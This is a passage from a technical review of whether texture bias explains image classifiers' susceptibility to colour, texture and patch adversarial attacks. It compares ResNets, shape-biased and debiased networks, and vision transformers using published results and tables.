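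A pasted patch may also not test texture preference at all. In a cue-conflict image, the shape and the texture belong to the same object, but a photograph of a dog with two squares of leopard fur pasted on it contains a dog and, arguably, some leopard. A network that labels this image "leopard" may be treating the squares as a second object rather than classifying the dog by its texture, much as it might label a picture of a desk and a computer mouse as either one.

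The squares may also contain more than texture. A square covering 4% of a 224-pixel-wide image is about 45 pixels wide, and each feature in the deepest layer that Yang and colleagues used covers 84 pixels. A square can therefore contain a whole piece of an object, such as an eye or part of a fin, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape.

Even on this reading, the network gives the target's name although the patches have no outline resembling the target and most of the original object remains visible. So a small amount of local evidence can outweigh an almost intact object. It is less clear whether a network needs texture bias for this to happen, since an attack by Yang and colleagues worked about equally well on a network trained on stylized images.

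### Errors that nobody optimised

Any optimised attack may succeed for reasons that have little to do with how networks normally make mistakes. Hoak and colleagues avoided this problem by studying unaltered photographs that fool networks. They used ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 such photographs from 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019).

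To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled photographs from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, a site for wildlife sightings. They discarded a photograph if either of two ResNet-50s classified it correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then kept at most 15 images of each confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, and picked clear photographs by hand. This reduced 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 80. The researchers estimate that people can classify about 90% of the collection.

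Hoak and colleagues had noticed that photographs misclassified as the same class often share a texture. For example, the ones that ResNet-50 called "honeycomb" looked alike on the surface although they showed different objects. To measure such links, they counted how often the network assigned computer-generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped" and "waffled", to each object class. The Texture Association Value of texture $i$ and class $j$ is

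$$\text{TAV}_{ij} = P(j \mid i)\,(1 - H_i)\; P(i \mid j)\,(1 - H_j)$$

Here $P(j \mid i)$ is the share of pictures of texture $i$ that the network assigns to class $j$, and $P(i \mid j)$ is the share of pictures assigned to class $j$ that show texture $i$. The entropy $H_i$ measures how widely the texture's pictures are spread over classes, and $H_j$ measures how widely the class's pictures are spread over textures. (Both presumably run from 0 to 1, since otherwise the brackets could be negative.) The value is high when the network labels most striped pictures "zebra", most pictures it labels "zebra" are striped, and neither the texture nor the class is linked to many others. Many of the strongest links make sense, such as waffled textures with waffle irons, but others are less expected, such as paisley with aprons.

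These links support part of the explanation, because they show that a texture with no object in the picture can lead a network to a particular class. The next step is to find out which texture is present in an ordinary photograph. Hoak and colleagues compare the network's output probabilities for the photograph, $p(x)$, with the row of association values for each texture, and choose the closest match:

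$$\text{texture}(x) = \arg\max_i \frac{p(x) \cdot \text{TAV}_i}{\|p(x)\|\,\|\text{TAV}_i\|}$$

They found that over 90% of ImageNet-A photographs lacked the texture most typical of their true class, and that up to 60% had the texture typical of the predicted class instead. They conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the method infers a photograph's texture only from the network's answer. Suppose the network is almost certain that a picture shows a honeycomb. Then $p(x)$ is close to 1 for "honeycomb" and close to 0 for everything else, and the formula picks whichever texture has the largest share of its row under "honeycomb". It picks the same texture for every picture that gets this confident answer, including the ordinary validation photographs from which Hoak and colleagues determined the class's typical texture. A confident error will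 therefore nearly always appear to have the predicted class's texture, even if bad lighting caused it. It will appear to have the true class's texture only if the two classes share one.

The same problem affects their finding that networks were up to 66 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the typical texture of their class. The method tends to assign some other texture to photographs that the network misclassifies, so the photographs without the typical texture are largely the ones the network got wrong.

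The problem remains despite the method's 61% agreement with human judgement. Agreement ranged from over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" to 13% for "cobwebbed", and the ten participants saw only ordinary validation photographs, most of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly. If the network correctly recognises a zebra, the method can report stripes without having detected any. It would be more useful to ask people to name the textures in ImageNet-A photographs without showing them the network's answers, then test whether those textures match the predicted classes.

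Hendrycks and colleagues found many kinds of error among tens of thousands of candidate photographs. Some seem to follow colour or texture. For example, a network called a dragonfly a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. Others follow the background, as when networks take wood as a cue for nails. Networks also labelled hummingbird feeders "hummingbird", and gave a swimming alligator unrelated labels from one video frame to the next. Because the researchers kept at most 15 images of each confusion, the mix of errors in their dataset, ImageNet-A, doesn't show how common each kind is.

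Several studies find that backgrounds and framing account for part of the difficulty. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, blame large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds. Models that first locate the object were much more accurate on ImageNet-A than classifiers built on the same networks. In a test of whether backgrounds mislead networks, *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) improved an ordinary ResNet-50's performance by 2.8%. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% by enlarging each photograph and keeping the centre.

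Enlarging the centre usually makes the object's own surface fill more of the picture, so accuracy should have fallen if that surface had been misleading the network. The background's texture could still have caused the errors. Leaves, gravel and woven cloth are all textures, and Wolff and Wolff found that ResNet-50 mostly followed shape when a white background replaced a textured one. The background explanation is therefore an alternative to the idea that networks judge objects by their surface, but it is compatible with the broader idea that they respond to texture anywhere in the picture.

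A more direct test is whether reducing a network's preference for texture reduces these errors. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues added stylized images to the training of a ResNet-50, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to only 2.30%. Training with CutMix raised it to 7.3%, and changing the architecture raised it to 14.6%. By 2023, CLIP had reached 71.3% in tests by Taesiri and colleagues. The result for stylized images is only weak evidence against texture bias as the main cause, because training on both stylized and ordinary images probably raised the network's shape bias only moderately. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 37% in a similar network. Hoak and colleagues also cite a training method that balances the two cues by using images with conflicting shape and texture, and this method did improve accuracy on ImageNet-A.

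## Do networks trained on stylized images resist colour and texture attacks?

If colour and texture attacks work because networks prefer texture, training that removes this preference should make networks harder to fool. In 2020 and 2023, two groups attacked a network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained partly on stylized images, and it was about as easy to fool as an ordinary ResNet-50. But this network was almost certainly Shape-ResNet, which prefers texture nearly as strongly as an ordinary ResNet-50, so the results are weak evidence about networks with a strong shape bias. Another network, trained on images with conflicting cues, resisted most of the attacks somewhat better. The network trained on stylized images alone has a shape bias of 81%, but its main test used small perturbations, not changes of colour or texture.

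### Textured patches

Yang and colleagues expected a network that relies on shape to be the best available defence against their patch attack, because the pasted squares leave most of an object's outline visible. They ran the attack on the "Shape-Network", their name for a network from Geirhos and colleagues. The attack chose its patches using this network's own output scores, so the result doesn't depend on how well an attack transfers from another network. The table gives the size of each square as a share of the image.

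| Attack | Measure | ResNet-50 | Shape-Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Untargeted, 2% squares | Accuracy | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Untargeted, 4% squares | Accuracy | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Targeted, 2% squares | Target class reached | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Targeted, 4% squares | Target class reached | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Targeted, 10% squares | Target class reached | 100.0% | 100.0% |

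(For the Shape-Network, the paper labels the smaller untargeted squares as 10% of the image. This must be a misprint, because the patches covered only 3.2% on average.)

These rates are so close to the limits that they could hide a difference in how hard the networks were to fool. The Shape-Network was slightly harder to fool in all five attacks. The gap was largest for targeted attacks with 2% squares, where the patches covered 8.4% of the image instead of 7.8% and the attack took 11% more queries. But ordinary networks also differ from each other by a few per cent. For example, the untargeted attack with 4% squares took more queries on ResNeXt-50, an ordinary convolutional network, than on the Shape-Network. If stylized training gave any protection here, it was very small.

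Yang and colleagues don't report attacking the Shape-Network with single-colour patches, which would have been a useful control. These patches rarely made ordinary networks predict the target class. If the Shape-Network had shifted from texture to shape, textured patches should have lost some of their advantage over plain ones. A network might also treat a pasted square as a second object, in which case even a strong preference for shape might not protect it.

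### Attacks transferred from a vision transformer

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, tested Shape-ResNet against a wider range of attacks. Jiang and colleagues later published the same figures for several of these attacks alongside results for newer ones. The repeated figures therefore count as evidence from only one experiment.

The researchers used 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. They computed each attack on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and then gave the altered images to other networks. The reported success rates include mistakes that a network also makes on the unaltered images. These mistakes matter less than usual because the images seem to be easy. ResNet-50 misclassified only 7.0% of the originals, compared with about 24% of the full validation set.

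Four of the attacks in the table change colour. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack shifts hue and saturation at random, and cAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, recolours the image. ColorFool changes colours freely only in regions where people are unlikely to notice, and Natural Color Fool is a stronger colour attack. The fifth attack, tAdv, adds texture from another image. ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Li, Yu and colleagues trained the debiased ResNet to use both shape and texture in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020).

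| Attack | ResNet-50 | Shape-ResNet | ResNet-152 | Debiased ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 49.7% | 49.6% | 41.4% | 35.1% |
| ColorFool | 35.7% | 35.0% | 28.8% | 20.3% |
| Natural Color Fool | 50.6% | 47.5% | 42.3% | 34.4% |
| cAdv | 26.1% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| tAdv | 25.8% | 25.4% | 22.3% | 16.4% |

Shape-ResNet was within one percentage point of ResNet-50 on every attack except Natural Color Fool, which fooled it 3.1 points less often. With 1,000 images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so even this difference could be due to chance. ReColorAdv, another colour attack that Chen and colleagues tried, fooled Shape-ResNet slightly more often than ResNet-50 (18.4% against 17.5%).

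The tAdv result is the least informative about texture, because the attack raised ResNet-50's error by only about 19 points and earlier tests suggest that it works partly as an ordinary small perturbation. The experiment therefore tests visible changes of colour much better than visible changes of texture.

### Which network did they attack?

Yang and colleagues describe the Shape-Network as trained on Stylized-ImageNet, but it is too accurate to be the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized images alone. That SIN-only network is 16 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on normal photographs, whereas the Shape-Network was 0.9 points more accurate. (The paper's text once gives the Shape-Network's accuracy as 77.7% instead of 73.7%, but either figure is far too high for the SIN-only network.) In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding network's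 error rate on unaltered images was 0.3 points lower than ResNet-50's.

Both figures fit Shape-ResNet, which is 0.6 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the full validation set, and Chen and colleagues also use that name. From accuracy on only 1,000 images, we can't quite rule out the network trained on stylized and ordinary images together without the final fine-tuning. That network is 1.5 points less accurate than the ordinary one, and its shape bias is only 37%.

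Shape-ResNet and an ordinary ResNet-50 were about equally easy to fool, but this doesn't establish whether the vulnerability comes from texture bias or from fragile features of any kind. Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet left Shape-ResNet with a shape bias of 23%, about the same as the ordinary ResNet-50's. Two networks with such similar texture biases should be about equally easy to fool if texture bias is the cause, but the result is also unsurprising if fragile features are the cause, because the networks probably learned similar features.

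Shape-ResNet recognises isolated shapes better than an ordinary ResNet-50 does, but this didn't make it harder to fool. To resist these attacks, a network may also need to follow shape when shape conflicts with other cues.

### Training on conflicting cues

The debiased network is the more interesting case, because it did resist the attacks better than ResNet-50. Li and colleagues trained it on ordinary photographs together with cue-conflict images, which they made by repainting one training photograph in the style of another. Unlike the paintings in Stylized-ImageNet, the photograph that supplies the texture has a class of its own, and the label includes both classes:

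$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_s + (1-\gamma)\, y_t$$

Here $y_s$ is the label of the image that supplies the shape, $y_t$ is the label of the image that supplies the texture, and γ is the weight on shape. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.8, so for a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, the network should give 80% of its probability to "chimpanzee" and 20% to "lemon". The network learns to follow only shape in these images if γ is 1, and only texture if γ is 0.

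Ordinary and cue-conflict images have quite different statistics, so during training the network rescales its features separately for each kind, while its filters learn from both. During testing, it uses only the scaling for ordinary images.

Li and colleagues illustrate the aim of debiasing with a photograph of a fur coat. A network trained to rely on shape classified it as a poncho, one trained to rely on texture classified it as an Egyptian cat, and the debiased network classified it correctly. Debiasing also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 23.8% to 28.4%, slightly above the 27.9% of a network trained with shape labels alone. On a set of texture photographs, the debiased networks did about as well as ordinary ones. Debiasing therefore seems to have improved the networks' use of shape without harming their use of texture.

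#### ResNet-50 or ResNet-152?

How much protection this training gave depends on the size of the debiased network that Chen and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues trained several sizes, and Chen and colleagues call the one they tested "ResNet50", but it may be a ResNet-152. It misclassified 4.1% of the unaltered images, which is 1.5 percentage points below the ordinary ResNet-152 (5.6%) and 2.9 below the ordinary ResNet-50 (7.0%). In Li and colleagues' own tests, debiasing improved accuracy by 1.2 points for ResNet-152 and 0.5 points for ResNet-50, so the gap from ResNet-152 is closer to the expected gain. The 1,000 images aren't typical of ImageNet, so this evidence is only suggestive, and it is safer to compare the debiased network with both.

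The comparison should also allow for the networks' different clean errors. Suppose that every image a network already got wrong stays wrong after the attack. If $a$ is the reported success rate and $e$ is the clean error, the share of correctly classified images that the attack breaks is

$$b = \frac{a-e}{1-e}$$

For hue and saturation shifts on ResNet-50, this is (49.7 − 7.0) / 93.0 = 45.9%. The last two columns of the table show how much lower the debiased network's rate is, as a proportion of each ordinary network's rate.

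| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Debiased | Reduction from ResNet-50 | Reduction from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts | 45.9% | 37.9% | 32.3% | 30% | 15% |
| ColorFool | 30.9% | 24.6% | 16.9% | 45% | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | 46.9% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 33% | 19% |
| cAdv | 20.5% | 15.1% | 12.6% | 39% | 17% |
| tAdv | 20.2% | 17.7% | 12.8% | 37% | 27% |

The attacks fooled the debiased network on 30% to 45% fewer images than its ordinary counterpart if it is a ResNet-50, and on 15% to 31% fewer if it is a ResNet-152. Chen and colleagues conclude that shape-texture debiased models are not particularly effective against these attacks. That is true of Shape-ResNet but too harsh on the debiased network, which did better than both ordinary networks against all five attacks.

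The texture-bias explanation predicts that debiasing should help more against texture attacks than against colour attacks. The size of the network also affects whether this happens. The reduction for tAdv, the texture attack, is in the middle of the range for the colour attacks when the comparison is with ResNet-50, but larger than the reductions for three of the four colour attacks when it is with ResNet-152. Neither result is strong evidence, because style transfer changes colours as well as texture, so the training should also have made the network less dependent on colour.

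#### Attacks that redraw the whole picture

The debiased network's advantage was smaller against newer attacks, which use a diffusion model to redraw the image. Chen and colleagues' attack finds the random noise from which the diffusion model would regenerate the photograph, then adjusts this noise so that the regenerated picture fools the surrogate. Jiang and colleagues do the same, but first fine-tune the diffusion model to reproduce the photograph more faithfully. They also tested DiffPGD-MI, which adds a small perturbation and then redraws the result.

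| Attack | ResNet-50 | Shape-ResNet | ResNet-152 | Debiased ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPGD-MI | 44.2% | 45.5% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' attack | 60.2% | 60.8% | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues' strongest attack | 75.4% | 75.5% | 75.4% | 72.4% |

The debiased network was at most 5 percentage points better than ResNet-50 against these attacks, and at most 3 points better than ResNet-152. One possible explanation is that the attacks also alter shape, in which case a preference for shape probably wouldn't help much. Chen and colleagues show a strawberry whose shape and colour both changed, and they acknowledge that their attack sometimes changes the main object. When Jiang and colleagues measured structural similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical, the attacks in this table scored between 0.61 and 0.71, while three colour attacks scored between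 0.79 and 0.98. But the score also falls when fine texture changes, so a low score doesn't prove that the outlines moved.

#### Is the protection due to shape?

Even where the debiased network did better, it may not be because it gives more weight to shape. Li and colleagues didn't measure its shape bias on the standard cue-conflict images. The training also exposed the network to many more combinations of colour and texture, which could help by itself. All these attacks came from ViT-B, so the results don't show how the network would do if attacked directly.

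Li and colleagues trained other networks on the same kind of cue-conflict images with shape labels, texture labels or a mixture, so the networks differ mainly in which cue they learned to follow. If relying on shape protects a network, the one trained with shape labels should be the hardest to fool with colour and texture attacks, and the one trained with texture labels the easiest. If all three did about equally well, the variety of the images would be the better explanation.

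Li and colleagues report an adversarial test only for the debiased networks and their ordinary counterparts. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. With changes of up to 16/255, debiasing raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.1% to 27.4%. FGSM is a weak attack because it takes only one step, and it doesn't test changes of colour or visible texture.

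### One perturbation for every image

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, did test the SIN-only network. They looked for a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_i L\big(F(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

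where $L$ is the network's loss on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The pattern δ is the same for every image, and in the main tests no pixel value could change by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The researchers computed a pattern for each of the four ResNet-50s of Geirhos and colleagues and for VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, using all 50,000 validation images. They then measured the share of images that each network misclassified. The columns show the network under attack, and the rates in bold are white-box attacks.

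| Pattern computed on | ImageNet only | Shape-ResNet | SIN and ImageNet | SIN only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 23.9% | 23.3% | 25.4% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | **92.5%** | 81.9% | 63.3% | 48.3% |
| Shape-ResNet | 85.4% | **88.2%** | 66.3% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-50, SIN and ImageNet | 86.9% | 85.5% | **91.7%** | 70.0% |
| ResNet-50, SIN only | 56.5% | 57.2% | 69.9% | **92.4%** |
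| VGG-19 | 50.1% | 46.8% | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.0% | 60.6% | 51.1% | 49.9% |

Shape-ResNet behaves much like the ordinary network. A pattern computed on either one fools the other more than 80% of the time. Co and colleagues note that the two patterns look alike, and suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet made Shape-ResNet stop using much of what it had learned from stylized images.

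The raw error rates make the SIN-only network look much easier to fool with patterns from other networks than it is. Its error is 48.3% with the ordinary ResNet-50's pattern, but it already misclassifies 39.8% of images with no pattern. After the same correction as before, the pattern causes errors on only about 14% of the images the network had classified correctly. With this correction, VGG-19's pattern causes errors on 8% of such images for the SIN-only network and 34% for the ordinary one, although their raw error rates are similar, at 44.6% and 50.1%.

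The SIN-only network seems to ignore many of the features through which these patterns fool ordinary networks. If it resisted the ordinary network's pattern only because the two networks are different, its own pattern should do equally little harm to the ordinary network, but that pattern makes about 43% of the ordinary network's correct answers wrong. The SIN-only network's pattern isn't unusually powerful either, since it fools VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 less often than the ordinary network's pattern does.

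However, a pattern computed directly on the SIN-only network fools it 92.4% of the time, or 87% after the correction, compared with 90% for the ordinary network. Co and colleagues conclude that stylized training changes which features a network is vulnerable to but does not remove the vulnerability. The fragile-feature account predicts this, whereas the texture-bias account predicts that the SIN-only network will keep its advantage under a white-box attack.

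White-box success rates this close to 100% could hide a real difference between the networks. Targeted patterns are a more sensitive test because most of them succeeded on only 50% to 70% of images. Co and colleagues made one for each of the 1,000 classes on three of the networks. The network trained on both kinds of image was slightly harder to fool than the other two, but the SIN-only network wasn't clearly harder to fool than the ordinary one. For example, a pattern aimed at "police van" succeeded on 55% of images for the ordinary network, 68% for the SIN-only network and 41% for the network trained on both. As in the corruption tests of Geirhos and colleagues, the network with the most shape bias was not the most robust.

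Combining the networks can help because patterns transfer poorly between some of them. Co and colleagues averaged the output probabilities of the ordinary, SIN-only and mixed networks. The combination got 76.0% of normal images right, nearly as many as the ordinary network. It got at least 20.4% right under any of the patterns, while the individual networks fell to about 8%. But none of these patterns was aimed at the combination, and an attacker who targeted all three networks at once might do better.

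All of these patterns change pixel values only slightly, so they don't show how the SIN-only network would respond to a green tint or a patch of fur. Because it was trained on random palettes, it might be unusually robust to wrong colours. The obvious next experiment is to run the colour and texture attacks on this network.

### Newer ways to raise shape bias

Researchers have since found other ways to make networks use shape more, but they have tested them mainly on noise, image damage and small perturbations. *Edges to Shapes to Concepts* (Tripathi, 2023) used an edge detector to make extra training images, which raised ResNet-152's shape bias by 5.89% and its performance on a standard set of damaged images by 14.2%. *Shift from Texture bias to Shape bias* (He, 2023) trained networks on images with deformed edges and reports better resistance to several kinds of perturbation noise. However,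 *Shape Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out of Distribution Robustness* (Qiu, 2024) found that texture-biased networks did better than shape-biased ones on several kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends an object's outline.

Girija penalises a ResNet-50 for retaining information about surface changes. Each training image is either left unchanged or given blur, speckle noise or altered colours, and a small side network predicts which. The main network adjusts its features to make this prediction harder. On cue-conflict images from ten familiar classes, the share of answers matching the texture fell from 55.1% to 29.7%, and the share matching the shape rose from 19.1% to 29.8%. Shape bias, the proportion of shape answers among those matching either shape or texture, therefore rose from about 26% to 50%.

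The only robustness test added speckle noise to the cue-conflict images. At the highest level of noise, the new network named the shape 48.1% of the time and the ordinary one 34.9%. This test favours the new network, because its training included speckle noise. The noise also hides the misleading texture. At a moderate level, the ordinary network named the shape 40.9% of the time, more than twice as often as with no noise.

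Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, took a trained network, spaced out the positions that each pooling step compares so that the step covers a wider area, and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points on silhouettes and 1.7 points on traffic signs, but fell by 0.9 points on sketches and 12.8 points on dog breeds. They didn't test robustness or measure shape bias with cue-conflict images, and the small, mixed gains are weak evidence that the network came to prefer shape.

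#### Stylized training for segmentation

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* applies stylized training to segmentation rather than classification, so the network assigns a class to every pixel. The researchers divided each street photograph into irregular cells and repainted some or all of them in the styles of different paintings. They scored shape bias by comparing a network's performance on images smoothed to remove texture with its performance on images shuffled to remove shape. For a convolutional network, repainting every cell raised this score by more than 30 percentage points.

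Their adversarial test was again FGSM, so it covers small perturbations but not recolouring or new textures. Training on stylized images usually improved robustness. However, the most robust convolutional networks had trained on images with only a quarter or half of the cells repainted, and these networks had less shape bias than those trained on fully stylized images. Networks trained on smoothed images had the highest shape scores but were the least robust, even compared with networks given ordinary training. Their shape scores are somewhat inflated because the shape test uses the same kind of smoothing as their training. Still, if shape bias were the main source of robustness, these networks should not have been the least robust.

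#### Learning from a camera that records no colour

The closest recent test to a colour attack comes from *The Shape of Events* (2026), which trained an ordinary ResNet-34 to match both the correct labels and the predictions of a network trained on event-camera recordings. An event camera registers changes in brightness at each pixel, so it captures edges well but not colour. The resulting ResNet-34 had a much higher shape bias. Shuffling the parts of an image also reduced its accuracy more than an ordinary network's, which suggests that it relies more on how the parts fit together.

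They then rotated the hue of whole images, which is how Hosseini and Poovendran change hue. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply at some angles, while the new network's stayed fairly steady. On greyscale images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4%, and the new network's only from 69.7% to 64.6%. But the researchers applied the same fixed rotations to every image, whereas an attacker would search for the worst colours for each one. Their adversarial tests allowed changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value. The new network also learned from a teacher trained without colour, so it may tolerate wrong hues because it relies less on colour rather than more on shape.

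## Do vision transformers resist colour and texture attacks better?

Some vision transformers resist colour attacks much better than ResNet-50 does, but others do no better than old convolutional networks. At least one modern convolutional network does as well as the more resistant transformers. Neither attention nor shape bias correctly predicts how the networks rank, and differences in training probably explain much of the variation. Transformers look stronger against texture attacks, but most of that evidence comes from tAdv, an attack that works partly as a small perturbation.

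### Shape bias in transformers

We might expect vision transformers to resist these attacks better, because they tend to follow shape more than convolutional networks do. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, found a higher shape bias in DeiT-S, a transformer, than in ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size. DeiT has essentially the ViT design but is trained on ImageNet alone, with heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images). *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) also found a higher shape bias in ViT than in traditional convolutional networks. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their very large transformer matched human shape bias better than any earlier model.

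Transformers of ordinary size still mostly follow texture. The table gives figures from Kim and colleagues, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes allowed as answers. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows, which shift from layer to layer.

| Network | Type | Shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 19% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
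| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 26% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 56% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 27% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 34% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 24% | 0.80 | 0.75 |

ViT-B has more shape bias than either ResNet, but Swin-B has less than ResNet-152, and Inception-v3 has far more than any of the transformers. The transformers are better at recognising both isolated shapes and isolated textures. These comparisons may overstate the effect of attention, because the transformers were trained with augmentation that mixes images, while the convolutional networks had only random crops. Kim and colleagues therefore compare networks only within each family.

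Several results suggest that training accounts for much of the difference. In *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), style augmentation and a loss that rewards consistent predictions across altered copies of an image raised shape bias in both ViT-S and ResNet-50. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that blur and colour changes during training may explain the shape bias of DINO, which was trained without labels. Training on Stylized-ImageNet has an even larger effect. Naseer and colleagues used it to train a DeiT-S that reached a shape bias of 93%, though its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was only 52.5%.

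A convolutional network can also match the shape bias of transformers without new training. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) kept only the strongest responses in trained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks. With the top 10% or 20% kept, their shape bias was at least as high as that of the best vision transformers in the comparison.

Attention may still help. In *How to augment your ViTs?*, ResNet-50 had much less shape bias than ViT-S even with the same augmentations. Transformers may also be good at separating an object from its background, which matters because ResNet-50 follows shape much more often when the background is plain. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained small classifiers on the features of vision transformers to tell objects from backgrounds, and found that many of the transformers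 represent this distinction partly through shape cues. Although the features contain this information, the network may not use it to name the object.

It is also unclear whether a transformer's shape bias reflects the overall arrangement of an object. Naseer and colleagues found that shuffling the parts of an image lowered the accuracy of DeiT networks less than that of convolutional ones, although it should have lowered accuracy more in a network that depended on overall shape.

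### Attacks computed on the transformer itself

Jiang and colleagues computed attacks, including Natural Color Fool, on two convolutional networks (MobileNet-v2 and ResNet-50) and two networks with attention (ViT-B and MobileViT-S). MobileViT-S mixes attention with convolution.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, built it from a library of colours that real things have in photographs. For each of 150 kinds of region, such as car or mountain, the library holds 20 sets of colours. The attack divides the picture into regions, draws a set for each, and mixes them into one target distribution $H$ according to the regions' sizes. It then recolours every pixel $x$ with the same linear map:

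$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_H$ are the average colours of the picture and the target, and $T$ is a 3 by 3 matrix that makes the spread of colours match. The attack tries 50 random draws, keeps the one that most misleads the surrogate, and adjusts $T$ slightly to mislead it further. It repeats this ten times and keeps the best result.

The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified when the attacker worked on that network directly.

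| Attack | MobileNet-v2 | ResNet-50 | MobileViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 90.8% | 88.0% | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| ColorFool | 93.3% | 90.1% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Natural Color Fool | 93.2% | 91.4% | 74.5% | 81.0% |
| cAdv | 96.6% | 97.2% | 84.3% | 96.5% |
| tAdv | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 93.5% |

The two networks with attention did better against almost every attack. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, ViT-B still classified 24% correctly under hue and saturation shifts, compared with 13% for ResNet-50. The advantage is real, since each network was attacked directly rather than with images made to fool another network, but it is modest because each colour attack still fooled the networks on most images.

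In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026), ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, resisted two of the same colour attacks better than the transformer Swin-B. Natural Color Fool succeeded on 66.2% of images against ConvNeXt and 83.6% against Swin-B. ColorFool succeeded on 49.8% against ConvNeXt and 60.6% against Swin-B. ConvNeXt also resisted Natural Color Fool better than any network in the table above.

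Song and colleagues' own attack gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A language model that can also read images proposes edits to the background, the weather, or the object's material and colour, and an image generator makes them. The attacker sees only the classifier's scores and may query it at most 100 times. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of images, Swin-B on 89.3%, DeiT-B on 88.0% and ConvNeXt on 87.2%. The attack combines several kinds of edit, so these figures can't isolate the effect of colour or texture, but they show no advantage for transformers over ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

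There is also some evidence that giving a transformer even more shape bias doesn't help. Naseer and colleagues attacked their networks with small perturbations and with an adversarial patch, a visible square designed to fool a network on almost any image. The ordinary transformers were more robust than the convolutional networks, but the transformers trained on Stylized-ImageNet were much more vulnerable than those trained on ImageNet. However, the stylized training used no augmentation and produced far less accurate networks, either of which could explain the result.

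### Attacks transferred from another network

Jiang and colleagues tested more networks with transfer attacks. They computed every attack in the next table on ResNet-50, then tried the images on other networks, including PVT-v2, another transformer.

| Network | Type | No attack | Hue and saturation | Natural Color Fool | tAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 5.6% | 46.5% | 60.5% | 30.2% |
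| DenseNet-161 | Convolutional | 6.3% | 41.9% | 48.5% | 28.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Convolutional | 8.7% | 28.8% | 32.4% | 21.6% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 4.8% | 25.9% | 33.6% | 27.0% |
| MobileViT-S | Mixed | 7.8% | 45.9% | 52.6% | 35.9% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 8.9% | 35.3% | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 3.5% | 20.3% | 19.8% | 15.2% |
| PVT-v2 | Transformer | 3.6% | 19.6% | 21.7% | 15.1% |

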